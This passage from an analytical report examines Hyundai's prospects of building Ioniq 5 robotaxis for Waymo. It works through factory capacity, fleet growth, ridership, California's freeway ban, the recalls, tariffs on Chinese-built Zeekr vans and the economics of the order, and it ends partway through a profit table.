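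InsideEVs describes the target as hardware kits, while Waymo used "units" in its February post and vehicles in its 2025 post. If Waymo sent kits elsewhere, for example to Toyota's factory in Japan, they would count towards a target measured in kits without adding any cars in Mesa.

The growth of Waymo's fleet gives a rough idea of the plant's actual output. Waymo had just over 1,500 vehicles in May 2025 and, according to regulatory filings cited by Quartz, roughly 4,000 a year later. That is a net gain of about 2,500, or 210 a month. The plant probably built somewhat more, because Waymo would also have retired some cars and had others waiting to enter service.

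At 2,500 cars a year, the Mesa plant would need eight years to fit out 20,000 Ioniq 5s, the low end of Muñoz's range, even if it worked on nothing else. It also has to fit out Ojais. Reaching the unconfirmed figure of 50,000 cars by the end of 2028 would require about 22,000 a year, nine times the recent pace.

The Metaplant in Georgia has far more capacity than Mesa. At 300,000 vehicles a year, it could in principle build 22,000 cars in less than a month. It is due to add another 200,000 a year by 2028, according to Hyundai Motor Group's *Hyundai Motor Company Unveils Bold 2030 Vision and Product Roadmap* (2025). That increase alone is at least twice what Mesa could handle, even if "tens of thousands" means close to 100,000.

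So the Arizona plant looks like the tighter limit, but the fleet figures probably understate what it could do. In May 2025 Waymo had only enough Jaguars left for a little over 2,000 more robotaxis, and the Ojai was just arriving. Those Jaguars would account for most of the fleet's growth over the next year. The plant may have been short of cars to work on. If so, regular deliveries from Hyundai would raise its output immediately, up to its capacity before the automated line is running.

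## How many cars can Waymo use, and what could slow it down?

Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about five times as many as it had in autumn 2026. That growth would let Hyundai sell Waymo thousands of Ioniq 5s a year, but deliveries would probably not reach "tens of thousands" before 2029. Waymo would also have to expand more than ten times as fast as it did between April and November 2026, while regulators are questioning whether its software fixes work.

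### The reported targets

Semafor broke the story on 19 October in DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). The plan also has an interim target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, according to the Reuters summary in Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). Semafor attributed the numbers to people familiar with the matter. Waymo did not immediately respond to Reuters and has not publicly committed to the reported targets.

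Waymo can afford the cars. It raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October it borrowed another $5 billion from lenders including PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street. If each new robotaxi costs $70,000 (an unconfirmed estimate of $50,000 for an Ioniq 5, plus $20,000 for the Waymo Driver), an extra 16,000 would cost about $1.1 billion, less than a quarter of the loan. The loan would cover them even at twice that price, with money left for depots and staff.

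Waymo's fleet size is relatively easy to check because the company must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, how many vehicles each recall covers. On 20 April 2026, Waymo had 3,791 cars capable of driving without a human, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The latest recalls cover 4,488 cars, apparently the whole driverless fleet, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

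That is a gain of about 700 cars in seven months, or 100 a month, roughly half the previous year's pace. The slowdown is consistent with Waymo running out of Jaguars to convert. In May, it had 3,871 fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway trips, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Unless Waymo has retired some of those since, no more than about 600 of the 4,488 can have the sixth-generation system.

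The 8,000 target now looks out of reach. Waymo would have needed to add about 3,500 cars in the six weeks after it filed the November recalls, or more than 80 a day. It might still claim 8,000 if it counts cars it has bought but not yet cleared for driverless use, since the recall figures leave those out.

For the end of 2027 the sum is

(20,000 − 4,000) / 14 months ≈ 1,140 cars a month

Starting from the November count gives nearly the same answer, because Waymo had more cars by then but less time left. If Waymo retired half of its old Jaguars by the end of 2027, it would need roughly another 140 cars a month to replace them.

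### Would there be enough passengers?

Waymo gives more than half a million paid rides a week, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Across 4,000 cars, that is about 18 rides per car per day. At the same rate, 20,000 cars would give 2.5 million rides a week, or 130 million a year. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, according to WardsAuto.

But the number of rides per car has been falling. In May 2025 Waymo was giving 250,000 rides a week with about 1,500 cars, or 24 per car per day. Since then its rides have doubled while its fleet has nearly tripled. Expansion into new cities probably explains much of this, because Waymo has to put enough cars on the streets to keep waiting times short before many people are used to the service. Some cars in the count may also not be carrying passengers yet.

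| Rides per car per day | Weekly rides needed to occupy 20,000 cars |
| --- | --- |
| 24 (May 2025) | 3.4 million |
| 18 (autumn 2026) | 2.5 million |
| 12 (if the decline continues) | 1.7 million |

Even the ridership in the bottom row is more than three times today's. Waymo could find some of those passengers in new places. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counts 15 American metropolitan areas in service and another dozen in preparation. If all 27 were running by the end of 2027, they would need to average about 93,000 rides a week each to sustain 18 rides per car, compared with an average of 33,000 across the current 15. So Waymo has to add cities and also find many more riders in the average city.

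Waymo could also carry somewhat more people without buying cars. If an average ride lasts 20 minutes, 18 rides occupy a car for six hours a day. Waymo can't fill all of the other 18 hours, since people travel at the same times of day and cars have to drive empty between passengers. But if it got back to 24 rides per car per day, it could carry a third more people with the same fleet. That would improve Waymo's finances and reduce the number of cars it needs from Hyundai.

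### How much of the growth could go to Hyundai?

Neither company has said how Waymo will divide its purchases between the Ioniq 5 and the Ojai, so the table shows three possible splits. All three assume that Waymo adds 1,100 cars a month, that Hyundai begins regular deliveries in January 2027, and that the pace stays the same after 2027.

| Hyundai's share of new cars | Ioniq 5s a month | Total by end of 2027 | Date total reaches 20,000 | Date total reaches 50,000 |
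| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 275 | 3,300 | early 2033 | early 2042 |
| 50% | 550 | 6,600 | early 2030 | mid-2034 |
| 75% | 825 | 9,900 | early 2029 | early 2032 |

Hyundai would not reach 20,000 cars before 2029 with any of these shares. The assumption of constant growth may be too pessimistic, because a company that had learned to add 1,100 cars a month might well add more. If Waymo doubled its purchases in 2028 and gave Hyundai half of them, Hyundai would reach 20,000 at the start of 2029 instead of 2030.

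50% is probably too high for 2027, because Waymo already carries the public in Ojais and might not open the Ioniq 5 to all riders until the middle of the year. Toyota's bZ4X should not account for much of the American growth that year, since Waymo plans to start with that car in Japan.

The reported order for 50,000 Ioniq 5s by 2028 doesn't fit these numbers well. Even if the deadline is the end of 2028, Hyundai would have to deliver nearly 2,100 cars a month, almost twice as many as Waymo would add from all its suppliers under the plan Semafor described. Either Waymo expects to grow much faster in 2028, or the reported size or date of the order is wrong. The date seems more likely to be wrong, because 50,000 cars over a longer contract would fit everything Muñoz has said.

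### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to ban its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. The pause affects five of its 15 markets (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The other ten never had freeway service.

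In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the Bay Area drove between cones marking closed lanes. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software and began to bring them back on 25 June. Passenger trips on freeways resumed around the end of July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

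Even after the fix, Waymo had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and Waymo sent out another update to keep its cars away from closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three cars entered lanes that workers had coned off three days after that update.

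Waymo had 13 such cases in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, with a major software fix in between. The comparison is rough, because the fleet had grown and Waymo had restricted its freeway driving for part of the spring. Even so, those numbers show little clear improvement. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

The problem also affects the sixth-generation technology the Ioniq 5 will use. The summer recall covered only fifth-generation cars, but Wilkins reports that the October and November incidents involved both the fifth and sixth generations. A new car with the same software would presumably make the same mistake.

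As of 5 December Waymo had not announced a return to freeways. The DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has set no timetable. The pause in the spring and summer lasted about ten weeks for passengers. Another pause that long would end in late January 2027, but this time Waymo can't decide by itself to resume in California. Potter says Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the California ban as covering tests too, so this testing presumably happens in other states.

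A long pause in freeway rides could raise or lower the number of cars Waymo buys from Hyundai. A 12-mile trip takes 15 minutes on a freeway at an average of 48 miles an hour and 36 minutes on city streets at 20 miles an hour. Waymo would need more cars to provide the same number of those rides, but many passengers would refuse to spend the extra 21 minutes, especially on the way to an airport. The loss of passengers seems likely to have the larger effect. City trips continue as before, so the pause alone should slow Waymo's purchases without stopping them.

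### The recalls

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November, each covering all 4,488 cars. One deals with closed freeway lanes and has no permanent fix yet, so Waymo's interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Rivers found this was still the case on 30 November.

The other recall concerns officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

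A software recall like this costs Waymo much less than an airbag recall costs a carmaker. Waymo owns every affected car and can change the software itself, without writing to owners or booking garages. It also does not have to send anything back to Hyundai, whose part of the vehicle is not at fault. Recalls threaten Waymo's growth when their remedies fail, because that gives regulators a reason to impose their own limits.

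NHTSA is already looking into one such case. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and reported no collisions. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had installed the fix everywhere.

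NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica.

Waymo sometimes deals with a weakness by limiting the conditions in which its cars may drive. In April, an empty car came to a flooded road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit and slowed down but didn't stop. Waymo then restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of floods while it worked on a permanent fix. This is a sensible precaution, but each restriction leaves the fleet with fewer trips to serve, especially if bad weather takes many cars off the road when people most want rides.

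### How good is the safety record?

Waymo tells its critics that its cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. According to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. Fortune reported the analysis that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*.

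Waymo's researchers set out their method in a 2025 paper on the first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and divided them by the miles its cars had driven without a human at the wheel. For the human rate, they used crash records and traffic estimates for the same areas, matching the types of road and vehicle. The reduction is then

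1 − (Waymo crashes per mile / human crashes per mile)

Comparing crash rates from the same places matters because city streets have more crashes per mile than the country as a whole. The national average would make any city taxi look worse than it is.

The researchers also had to allow for crashes that people never report to the police. Federal researchers estimate that these make up about 32% of crashes with non-fatal injuries. Adding them raises the human crash rate, which helps Waymo in the comparison, but some correction is fair because Waymo has to report its own crashes either way. Without a correction of that size, the latest figure would still be a reduction of about 74%, down from 82%.

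A 2024 study by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, only partly independent because Waymo co-wrote it, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. It found 92% fewer claims for injuries and 88% fewer for property damage. Claims depend on who was to blame as well as on how many crashes happened, so this is a different kind of evidence for the same conclusion.

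Outside researchers have been more doubtful about the effect on deaths. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless-car safety, argued, when Waymo had driven far fewer miles, that it had not driven enough to show that its cars kill fewer people. Fatal crashes are so rare that showing this takes a very large number of miles. If a fleet drives *N* miles without a death, the highest death rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3 / *N*. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to calculate that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

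Waymo has now driven about that far, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Nobody would blame the Waymo, but the simple calculation no longer applies once a fleet has been in a fatal crash, and it takes more miles to reach the same confidence.

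The comparison also uses average human driving, which includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes. That is the right standard for judging whether robotaxis reduce injuries on today's roads, though a sober professional driving a new Ioniq 5 would be harder to beat.

The evidence for fewer injuries looks strong, and it does not contradict the DMV. The cars in the closed lanes hit nobody, so those incidents don't appear in the crash figures. But a car that drives at speed through a work site could kill several people at once, and a regulator can reasonably act before that happens. Most of Waymo's recorded miles are also from city streets, since Waymo opened freeway trips to the public only in November 2025.

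### Permits

No federal agency issues a general licence to run robotaxis, so Waymo needs permission state by state. California, among the strictest states, requires one permit from the DMV to run cars without drivers and another from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Arizona has required much less, which helps explain why Waymo began its driverless service in Phoenix.

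Waymo was operating in eight states by September 2026, according to Stumpf's count. Laws have kept it out of some large markets. In early 2026, for example, New York State still required a human driver in the car. Waymo can probably reach 20,000 cars without New York if ridership grows in the cities it already serves. If it has to rely on new cities, being shut out of the country's biggest taxi market makes reaching that number harder.

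Regulators can also shrink a fleet already in service. In August 2023, after a series of crashes, the California DMV had Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, halve its San Francisco fleet. That October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The agency has been much more lenient with Waymo, which has kept its city service. If another freeway fix fails, or a robotaxi hurts a construction worker, a cap on the number of cars would be a natural next step, and it would hurt Hyundai's order more than the freeway ban has.

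### Depots, charging and remote staff

Every new car needs somewhere to park, charge and get cleaned. Suppose a robotaxi drives 150 miles a day and uses 60 kilowatt-hours, including the power for its sensors and computers. A fleet of 20,000 would then use 1.2 million kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 50 megawatts. If each fast charger could serve 20 cars a day, Waymo would need about 1,000 chargers, 800 more than it would need for its current 4,000 cars.

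Spread over 15 to 27 cities, that means roughly 30 to 53 new chargers in each. Waymo has plenty of money to buy them, but finding sites near passengers and getting the local utility to connect them takes longer. If a depot opens six months late, its cars have nowhere to charge. Such delays seem more likely to hold up expansion in particular cities than to stop the national plan.

Remote staff help cars that get stuck, normally by answering a request from the software or suggesting a route while the Waymo Driver keeps control. Stumpf describes them as steering the cars from a distance, which is not how they normally work. Waymo's summer fix for construction zones included using remote assistance more, so it may need more remote staff even before the fleet grows.

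Many cars can need help at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that staff fell behind and some cars blocked junctions. Suppose 40 people are on duty for a city and each request takes 30 seconds. If 270 cars, the present average per city, each sent one request at the same time, the staff would clear them in just over three minutes. With 1,300 cars, the average if Waymo put all 20,000 into its existing 15 cities, the last car would wait about 16 minutes. Waymo would have to hire more people or train the software to manage without them before the larger fleet arrived.

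## Why would Waymo buy from Georgia as well as from China?

The tariff on a Chinese-made electric car is now more than the car costs, and Congress may soon ban such cars altogether. This is a problem for Waymo, whose other new robotaxi, the Ojai, comes from China. A Georgia-built Ioniq 5 avoids the tariff and much of the political risk, though it lacks the Ojai's cabin, which was designed around passengers.

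### The Ojai

Waymo and Zeekr announced their partnership in 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). The partnership produced a four-seat minivan designed for ride-hailing, with a flat floor, a low step, wide sliding doors and braille labels. The steering wheel is removable, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build*.

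Zeekr builds the van in the Chinese port city of Ningbo and ships it to Waymo's plant in Mesa, Arizona, where the Waymo Driver is installed. According to Electrek's *You can now ride a Chinese EV in the US*, the van arrives without Chinese sensors or connectivity hardware, but the bodywork, battery and cabin are all Zeekr's. That makes it closer to a finished car than to the stripped shell that reports often describe.

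More than 3,200 of these vans have come through the Port of Los Angeles since 2024, over 2,600 of them in 2026. newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026) reports this count, which the trade-data company ImportGenius made for Forbes. The count is a minimum, because it includes only customs documents that name Zeekr or the model. The documents don't name Waymo, but Zeekr has no other known American customer for the van. Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (2026) reports that the research firm MoffettNathanson expects the total to reach 5,000 by the end of the year.

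Waymo has therefore imported far more Ojais than it has put on the road. Its November recalls suggest that only about 600 of its driverless cars have the sixth-generation system. So a shortage of vehicles can't explain why the fleet grew slowly in the second half of 2026. Waymo may be stocking up in case it can no longer import them, though it hasn't said so.

### What does an Ojai cost?

The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the finished vehicle costs roughly $125,000. Molla, in *What Waymo's new van means for Tesla*, breaks that down into about $38,000 for the van and $85,000 for the driverless equipment. Those two add up to $123,000, so the estimate appears to leave out the tariff. The $38,000 is the retail price of a similar Zeekr, and Waymo may pay a different price.

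The equipment figure now looks too high. Waymo reportedly says its sixth-generation Driver costs under $20,000, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) estimates about $25,000 before installation. An Ojai with $20,000 of equipment costs about $106,500 including the tariff, which fits Carscoops' estimate of more than $100,000. Morgan Stanley's total may be roughly right, but only because its two errors partly cancel out.

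Even at that price, the Ojai is much cheaper than the Jaguar it replaces. The Next Web puts the Jaguar robotaxi at about $200,000, including its older and more expensive sensors.

### How high is the tariff?

Published figures for US duties on Chinese electric cars range from 100% to 127.5%, probably because they include different charges. The United States has a 100% tariff on these cars, which Gizmodo's *Waymo Is Bringing Chinese EVs to American Streets* says comes on top of other import duties. Adding the ordinary 2.5% duty on cars gives CleanTechnica's 102.5%. Also adding the 25% tariff on imported cars that President Trump introduced in 2025 gives the 127.5% that Forbes, newmobility.news and Electrek use. The highest figure is probably right, since it seems to be the only one that includes every charge.

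If Waymo pays Zeekr a price *P* and the tariff rate is *t*, then

cost on arrival = *P* × (1 + *t*)

At $38,000 and 127.5%, that is about $86,500. For 3,200 vans, the tariff alone would come to about $155 million.

Waymo pays less in tariffs by importing the van without the Waymo Driver, because the tariff applies only to what crosses the border. If Zeekr installed $20,000 of equipment in Ningbo, Waymo could owe another $25,500 in tariffs on each van. The Next Web says stripping the van cuts its taxable value to between $10,000 and $20,000. That seems low for a vehicle with a cabin and a 93-kilowatt-hour battery, and the other estimates apply the tariff to about $38,000.

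The comparison with Hyundai depends on who is right. The table uses $38,000 for the Ojai and the unconfirmed press estimate of $50,000 for Waymo's Ioniq 5.

| Cost per car | Ojai | Ioniq 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle | $38,000 | $50,000 |
| Tariff at 127.5% | $48,500 | none |
| Waymo Driver | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $106,500 | $70,000 |

On these figures, choosing the Ioniq 5 saves Waymo $36,500 a car, or $365 million on 10,000 cars. But if Waymo pays only $20,000 for a stripped van, the van costs $45,500 on arrival, slightly less than the Hyundai. Hyundai's price may also have to cover tariffs on imported parts. On the other hand, Molla lists an ordinary Ioniq 5 at $35,000, so a $50,000 price would leave $15,000 for the backup systems, the powered doors and Hyundai's extra profit. Waymo might be able to negotiate some of that $15,000 off the price.

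The tariff rate at which the two vehicles cost the same is

*t* = 50,000 / 38,000 − 1 ≈ 32%

When Waymo chose Zeekr in 2021, the combined tariff on a Chinese electric car was 27.5%, just under that threshold. The United States raised it to more than 100% in September 2024. That month, the *Electronic Times* linked Waymo's talks with Hyundai to the tariff, though neither company has confirmed the link.

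### The rule on Chinese technology

A company willing to pay the tariff must still comply with a Commerce Department rule on connected cars, which exchange data with the outside world. The department adopted the rule in January 2025 out of concern that foreign access could expose information about drivers or let someone manipulate a car remotely. According to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026), it restricts certain Chinese and Russian technology in vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, which include ordinary cars and vans. The software restrictions apply from model year 2027. The hardware restrictions generally begin with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for hardware without a model year.

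Waymo says it complies because Zeekr supplies only the basic vehicle and Waymo adds its own driving and connectivity technology in Arizona, Axios reports. This looks right for the technology. Waymo is also removing the Chinese connectivity hardware about three model years before the hardware deadline.

Ownership poses a harder legal question, because the rule also bars carmakers under Chinese control from selling new connected cars in the United States, even when the technology inside is American. Waymo's arrangement seems to avoid this ban because Zeekr hands over the van without a connection, and Waymo, an American company, adds it. As of 5 December 2026, no public Commerce Department ruling on that argument had surfaced.

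In June 2026, the department amended the rule to limit a temporary exemption for public roads to testing, so the exemption can't cover paid rides. It also set up a registry of approved suppliers, which lets carmakers use otherwise prohibited products from suppliers that have shown they dealt with the security risks, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).

The rule applies to cars assembled in America too. Hyundai has to keep prohibited Chinese software out of the Ioniq 5, and Waymo's installation in Arizona has to meet the same standard for both vehicles.

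### What do members of Congress object to?

Some senators worry about spying. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, wrote that adversaries could use a car's sensors to map infrastructure and track Americans. A Waymo spokesman replied that the company shared their concerns, but that the risks arise when Chinese-developed driving and connectivity technology operates on American roads. The Washington Free Beacon's *Waymo Renames Its New Driverless Cars* reports both statements.

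At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the United States was "locked in a race with Chinese companies" over autonomous vehicles. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, then challenged him over Waymo's use of a Chinese vehicle, according to Carscoops.

Waymo's answer about American technology addresses the spying objection fairly well, but it doesn't address the objection to importing Chinese cars at all, because an Ojai is still Chinese-built after its modem is removed. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that China wants to dominate the world car market and must not get "a foothold in America".

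Moreno and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced a bill on 29 April that would close this gap. The U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026) would prohibit the import, manufacture or sale of connected vehicles made or designed in China from 1 January 2027. The ban would apply even if someone removed the Chinese technology before import or planned to install other technology afterwards. Those clauses seem to fit the Ojai, and a summary from the Office of Senator Bernie Moreno (2026) names Zeekr's owner, Geely, as one of the companies the bill targets.

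Moving production out of China wouldn't make the Ojai legal either, because the bill also covers any manufacturer in which Chinese companies hold more than 15%. Geely owns Volvo, which has a factory in South Carolina, but an Ojai built there would still be illegal. The bill's exception for testing and evaluation wouldn't cover carrying paying passengers.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the bill by a unanimous voice vote in July, but its chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that the bill needed substantial revision (Li, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, 2026). On 2 December the sponsors announced an agreement between the two chambers, which Slotkin called a deal in principle (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles*, 2026). Both chambers still have to vote. If they don't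 pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Waymo told Axios in September that it supported the bill's broader aims. It said the House and Senate versions included "strict protections with which we intend to comply". To comply with the April text, Waymo would have to stop importing Ojais for passenger service from January. It may expect a less strict final version, or it may already have enough vans to get through the change.

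### What would a ban mean for Hyundai?

It would make Hyundai much more important to Waymo's American growth. If Waymo has imported 5,000 Ojais by the end of December and Congress lets it finish and use them all, it would have nearly 9,000 robotaxis, including those already in service. To reach the reported goal of 20,000 by the end of 2027, it would need about 11,000 more from another supplier, or over 900 a month. Hyundai is the only other company preparing a vehicle for Waymo's American service, since Toyota's is to start in Japan.

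Waymo might not be able to use its whole stock of vans, because the April text bans the "manufacture" of these vehicles as well as their import. A court or the Commerce Department could decide that fitting the Waymo Driver to a van already in Mesa counts as manufacture. The bill also requires the department to regulate related transactions, which it defines broadly enough to include installation, software updates and repairs. It is unclear whether those regulations would cover vans imported before the deadline, and the final bill may differ.

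Axios suggests that Waymo could respond to a ban by sending future Zeekr vans to robotaxi markets overseas and using the Ioniq 5 in the United States. The Driver's modular design makes that plausible. But Waymo would first have to finish validating the Ioniq 5, and a ban in January would come months before the car is likely to carry public passengers.

### Would two suppliers make sense anyway?

Waymo would probably want both suppliers even if Congress did nothing. If it buys half its cars from each company and one factory stops for three months, its fleet can keep growing at half speed. It can also make the suppliers compete on price. Stumpf names both Hyundai and Geely as partners Waymo needs for its expansion. Waymo hasn't publicly said that Hyundai is a backup in case it loses Zeekr, but that is a fairly safe inference.

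An American factory has political risks too, as the 2025 immigration raid beside the Metaplant showed. But an import ban would be more serious than a raid because it could end production rather than delay it.

Running two models also costs money, because Waymo has to validate each one separately, keep two sets of spare parts and train mechanics on both. It designed the Mesa plant to handle several models at once, which limits the extra cost of installation but not those other costs.

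The difference between the cars may matter more to passengers than to Waymo's finances. The Ioniq 5 can carry as many people as the four-seat Ojai if Waymo leaves the driver's seat empty, but one of them has to sit in front and the others share a bench. It is also harder to get into because it lacks the Ojai's low step and sliding doors. There is no published estimate of what these drawbacks would cost Waymo. If each car lost two $20 rides a day because of them, Waymo would lose $14,600 per car a year, which in two and a half years would cancel the $36,500 it saved by buying the Hyundai. A loss that large seems unlikely for ordinary city trips, given how many people already ride in Waymo's Jaguars.

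### What if Chinese cars get in?

Johnson reported that on the day Muñoz promised "tens of thousands" of cars for Waymo, he also warned that cheaper Chinese electric cars could arrive in large numbers in the United States next.

He had some reason to worry. The Lowy Institute quotes Trump as saying in Detroit in January 2026 that the country should "Let China come in". Days later Canada agreed to admit nearly 50,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a reduced tariff. By April, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, were expected to discuss lowering the American barriers at their next summit, according to Bloomberg's *Cheap Chinese Cars Are Waiting to Be Unleashed on American Roads* (2026). The high American tariff was still in place in August.

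A small tariff cut would make little difference to Hyundai's position with Waymo. On the estimates above, the tariff would have to fall from 127.5% to below 32% before the Ojai became the cheaper vehicle. With no tariff, the Ojai would cost $12,000 less than the Ioniq 5 and have the better cabin. Waymo's main reasons for buying from Georgia would then be a second source of supply and the chance that a later government would restore the tariff.

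Hyundai would also face more competition for ordinary buyers. Lee Ho-geun, a professor of automotive engineering at Daeduk University in South Korea, expects it could lose much of its American market for electric cars and hybrids if cheap Chinese models arrive. bne IntelliNews' *Trump backing of Chinese EVs threatens Hyundai* reports that he also doubts Chinese companies could keep their prices so low if they had to build new supply chains in the United States. If those models did arrive, the Metaplant could lose retail sales just as Waymo gained a reason to buy fewer Ioniq 5s. The bill in Congress would protect Hyundai's sales to both retail buyers and Waymo, because it would keep Chinese cars out whatever happened to the tariff.

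## What is the work worth to Hyundai?

Building cars for Waymo would help the Georgia factory modestly and Hyundai as a whole very little. If Waymo bought 50,000 Ioniq 5s over four years at the price in press reports, the order would use about 4% of the plant's capacity and bring in about 0.5% of Hyundai's revenue. Muñoz says the business already makes a profit, which may be true in a narrow sense, but nobody outside the company can check it.

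### Can it already be profitable?

Muñoz made the claim in September, before regular deliveries to Waymo had begun, so the profit must have come from something else, unless he meant expected profit.

Hyundai had supplied some cars by then. Waymo had been testing Ioniq 5s since late 2025 and presumably paid for them, though neither company has said how many. If Waymo had bought 500 at $50,000 each, Hyundai would have taken in $25 million, less than 0.1% of its quarterly revenue.

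Motional was another customer. According to Nam, its pilot began in 2022, so it needed cars well before Waymo did. But Hyundai Motor Group owns most of Motional, so any profit on those cars is largely the group's own money moving between its companies. S&P Global's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors* reports that Uber also planned to put 500 Ioniq 5s on the road in 2026 to collect driving data for self-driving companies. The engineering firm Roush adds the sensors, so for Hyundai these are close to ordinary sales.

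Engineering fees could matter more than any of these sales. A customer that wants a special version of a car may pay the carmaker to develop it. If Waymo paid for the design of the backup steering and brakes, Hyundai could have made money before building any production cars. Neither company has disclosed such a payment.

Or Muñoz may have meant only that Waymo has agreed to pay more for each car than it costs to build. That seems the most likely reading, since a chief executive could fairly call such a contract profitable even without large sales before September. The contract would be little evidence that the whole business covers its costs. 金融界 repeats the claim but takes it from the same speech, so its report doesn't count as confirmation.

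Hyundai's accounts don't show what the robotaxi work is worth because they don't list robotaxi revenue separately. For the third quarter of 2026, the company divided its revenue of 45.11 trillion won into 33.06 trillion from cars and 12.05 trillion from finance and other activities, according to 송 (2026), in *현대차, 3분기 영업익 5.5% 증가…연간 판매·영업이익률 목표 하향[컨콜]*.

Hyundai is unlikely to have to report its robotaxi business separately soon. International accounting standards generally require a company to do so once a business reaches 10% of revenue, profit or assets. At the quarter's average exchange rate of 1,423 won to the dollar, Hyundai's revenue was running at about $127 billion a year. To reach a tenth of that at $50,000 per robotaxi, Hyundai would have to sell more than 250,000 a year, which would take up nearly all of the Georgia plant's capacity. Hyundai could publish the figures voluntarily,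 and may eventually want to if robotaxis are becoming "a business unit on itself".

### How a car for Waymo earns money

Suppose Hyundai builds *N* cars for Waymo at a price *p*, and each has a variable cost *v*, mostly parts and batteries. The project also has a one-off cost *S*, for designing the backup systems and adapting the production line. If the line would otherwise be idle, then

profit added = *N* × (*p* − *v*) − *S*

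The plant's fixed costs drop out, since Hyundai pays them anyway, and *p* − *v* is each car's contribution towards them.

The price is the only one of these figures that has been made public, and it is unreliable. Gasgoo's *Behind a Potential $2.5B Deal*, the source of the $50,000 estimate, attributes the order to unnamed people familiar with the matter. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Looking to Buy 50,000 Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robotaxis for $2.5 Billion* (2026) questions the price because no version of the Ioniq 5 costs private buyers close to that much, although the ordinary car lacks Waymo's modifications.

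For an example, take $50,000 as the price and assume a variable cost of $43,000 and a one-off cost of $150 million. Each car then contributes $7,000, and 50,000 cars would add

50,000 × $7,000 − $150 million = $200 million

With 20,000 cars, Hyundai would lose $10 million. It would need to sell about 21,400 to break even. Small changes in price make a large difference:

| Price per car | Profit added by 20,000 cars | Profit added by 50,000 cars |
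| --- | --- | --- |
| $47,000 | −$70 million | $50 million |
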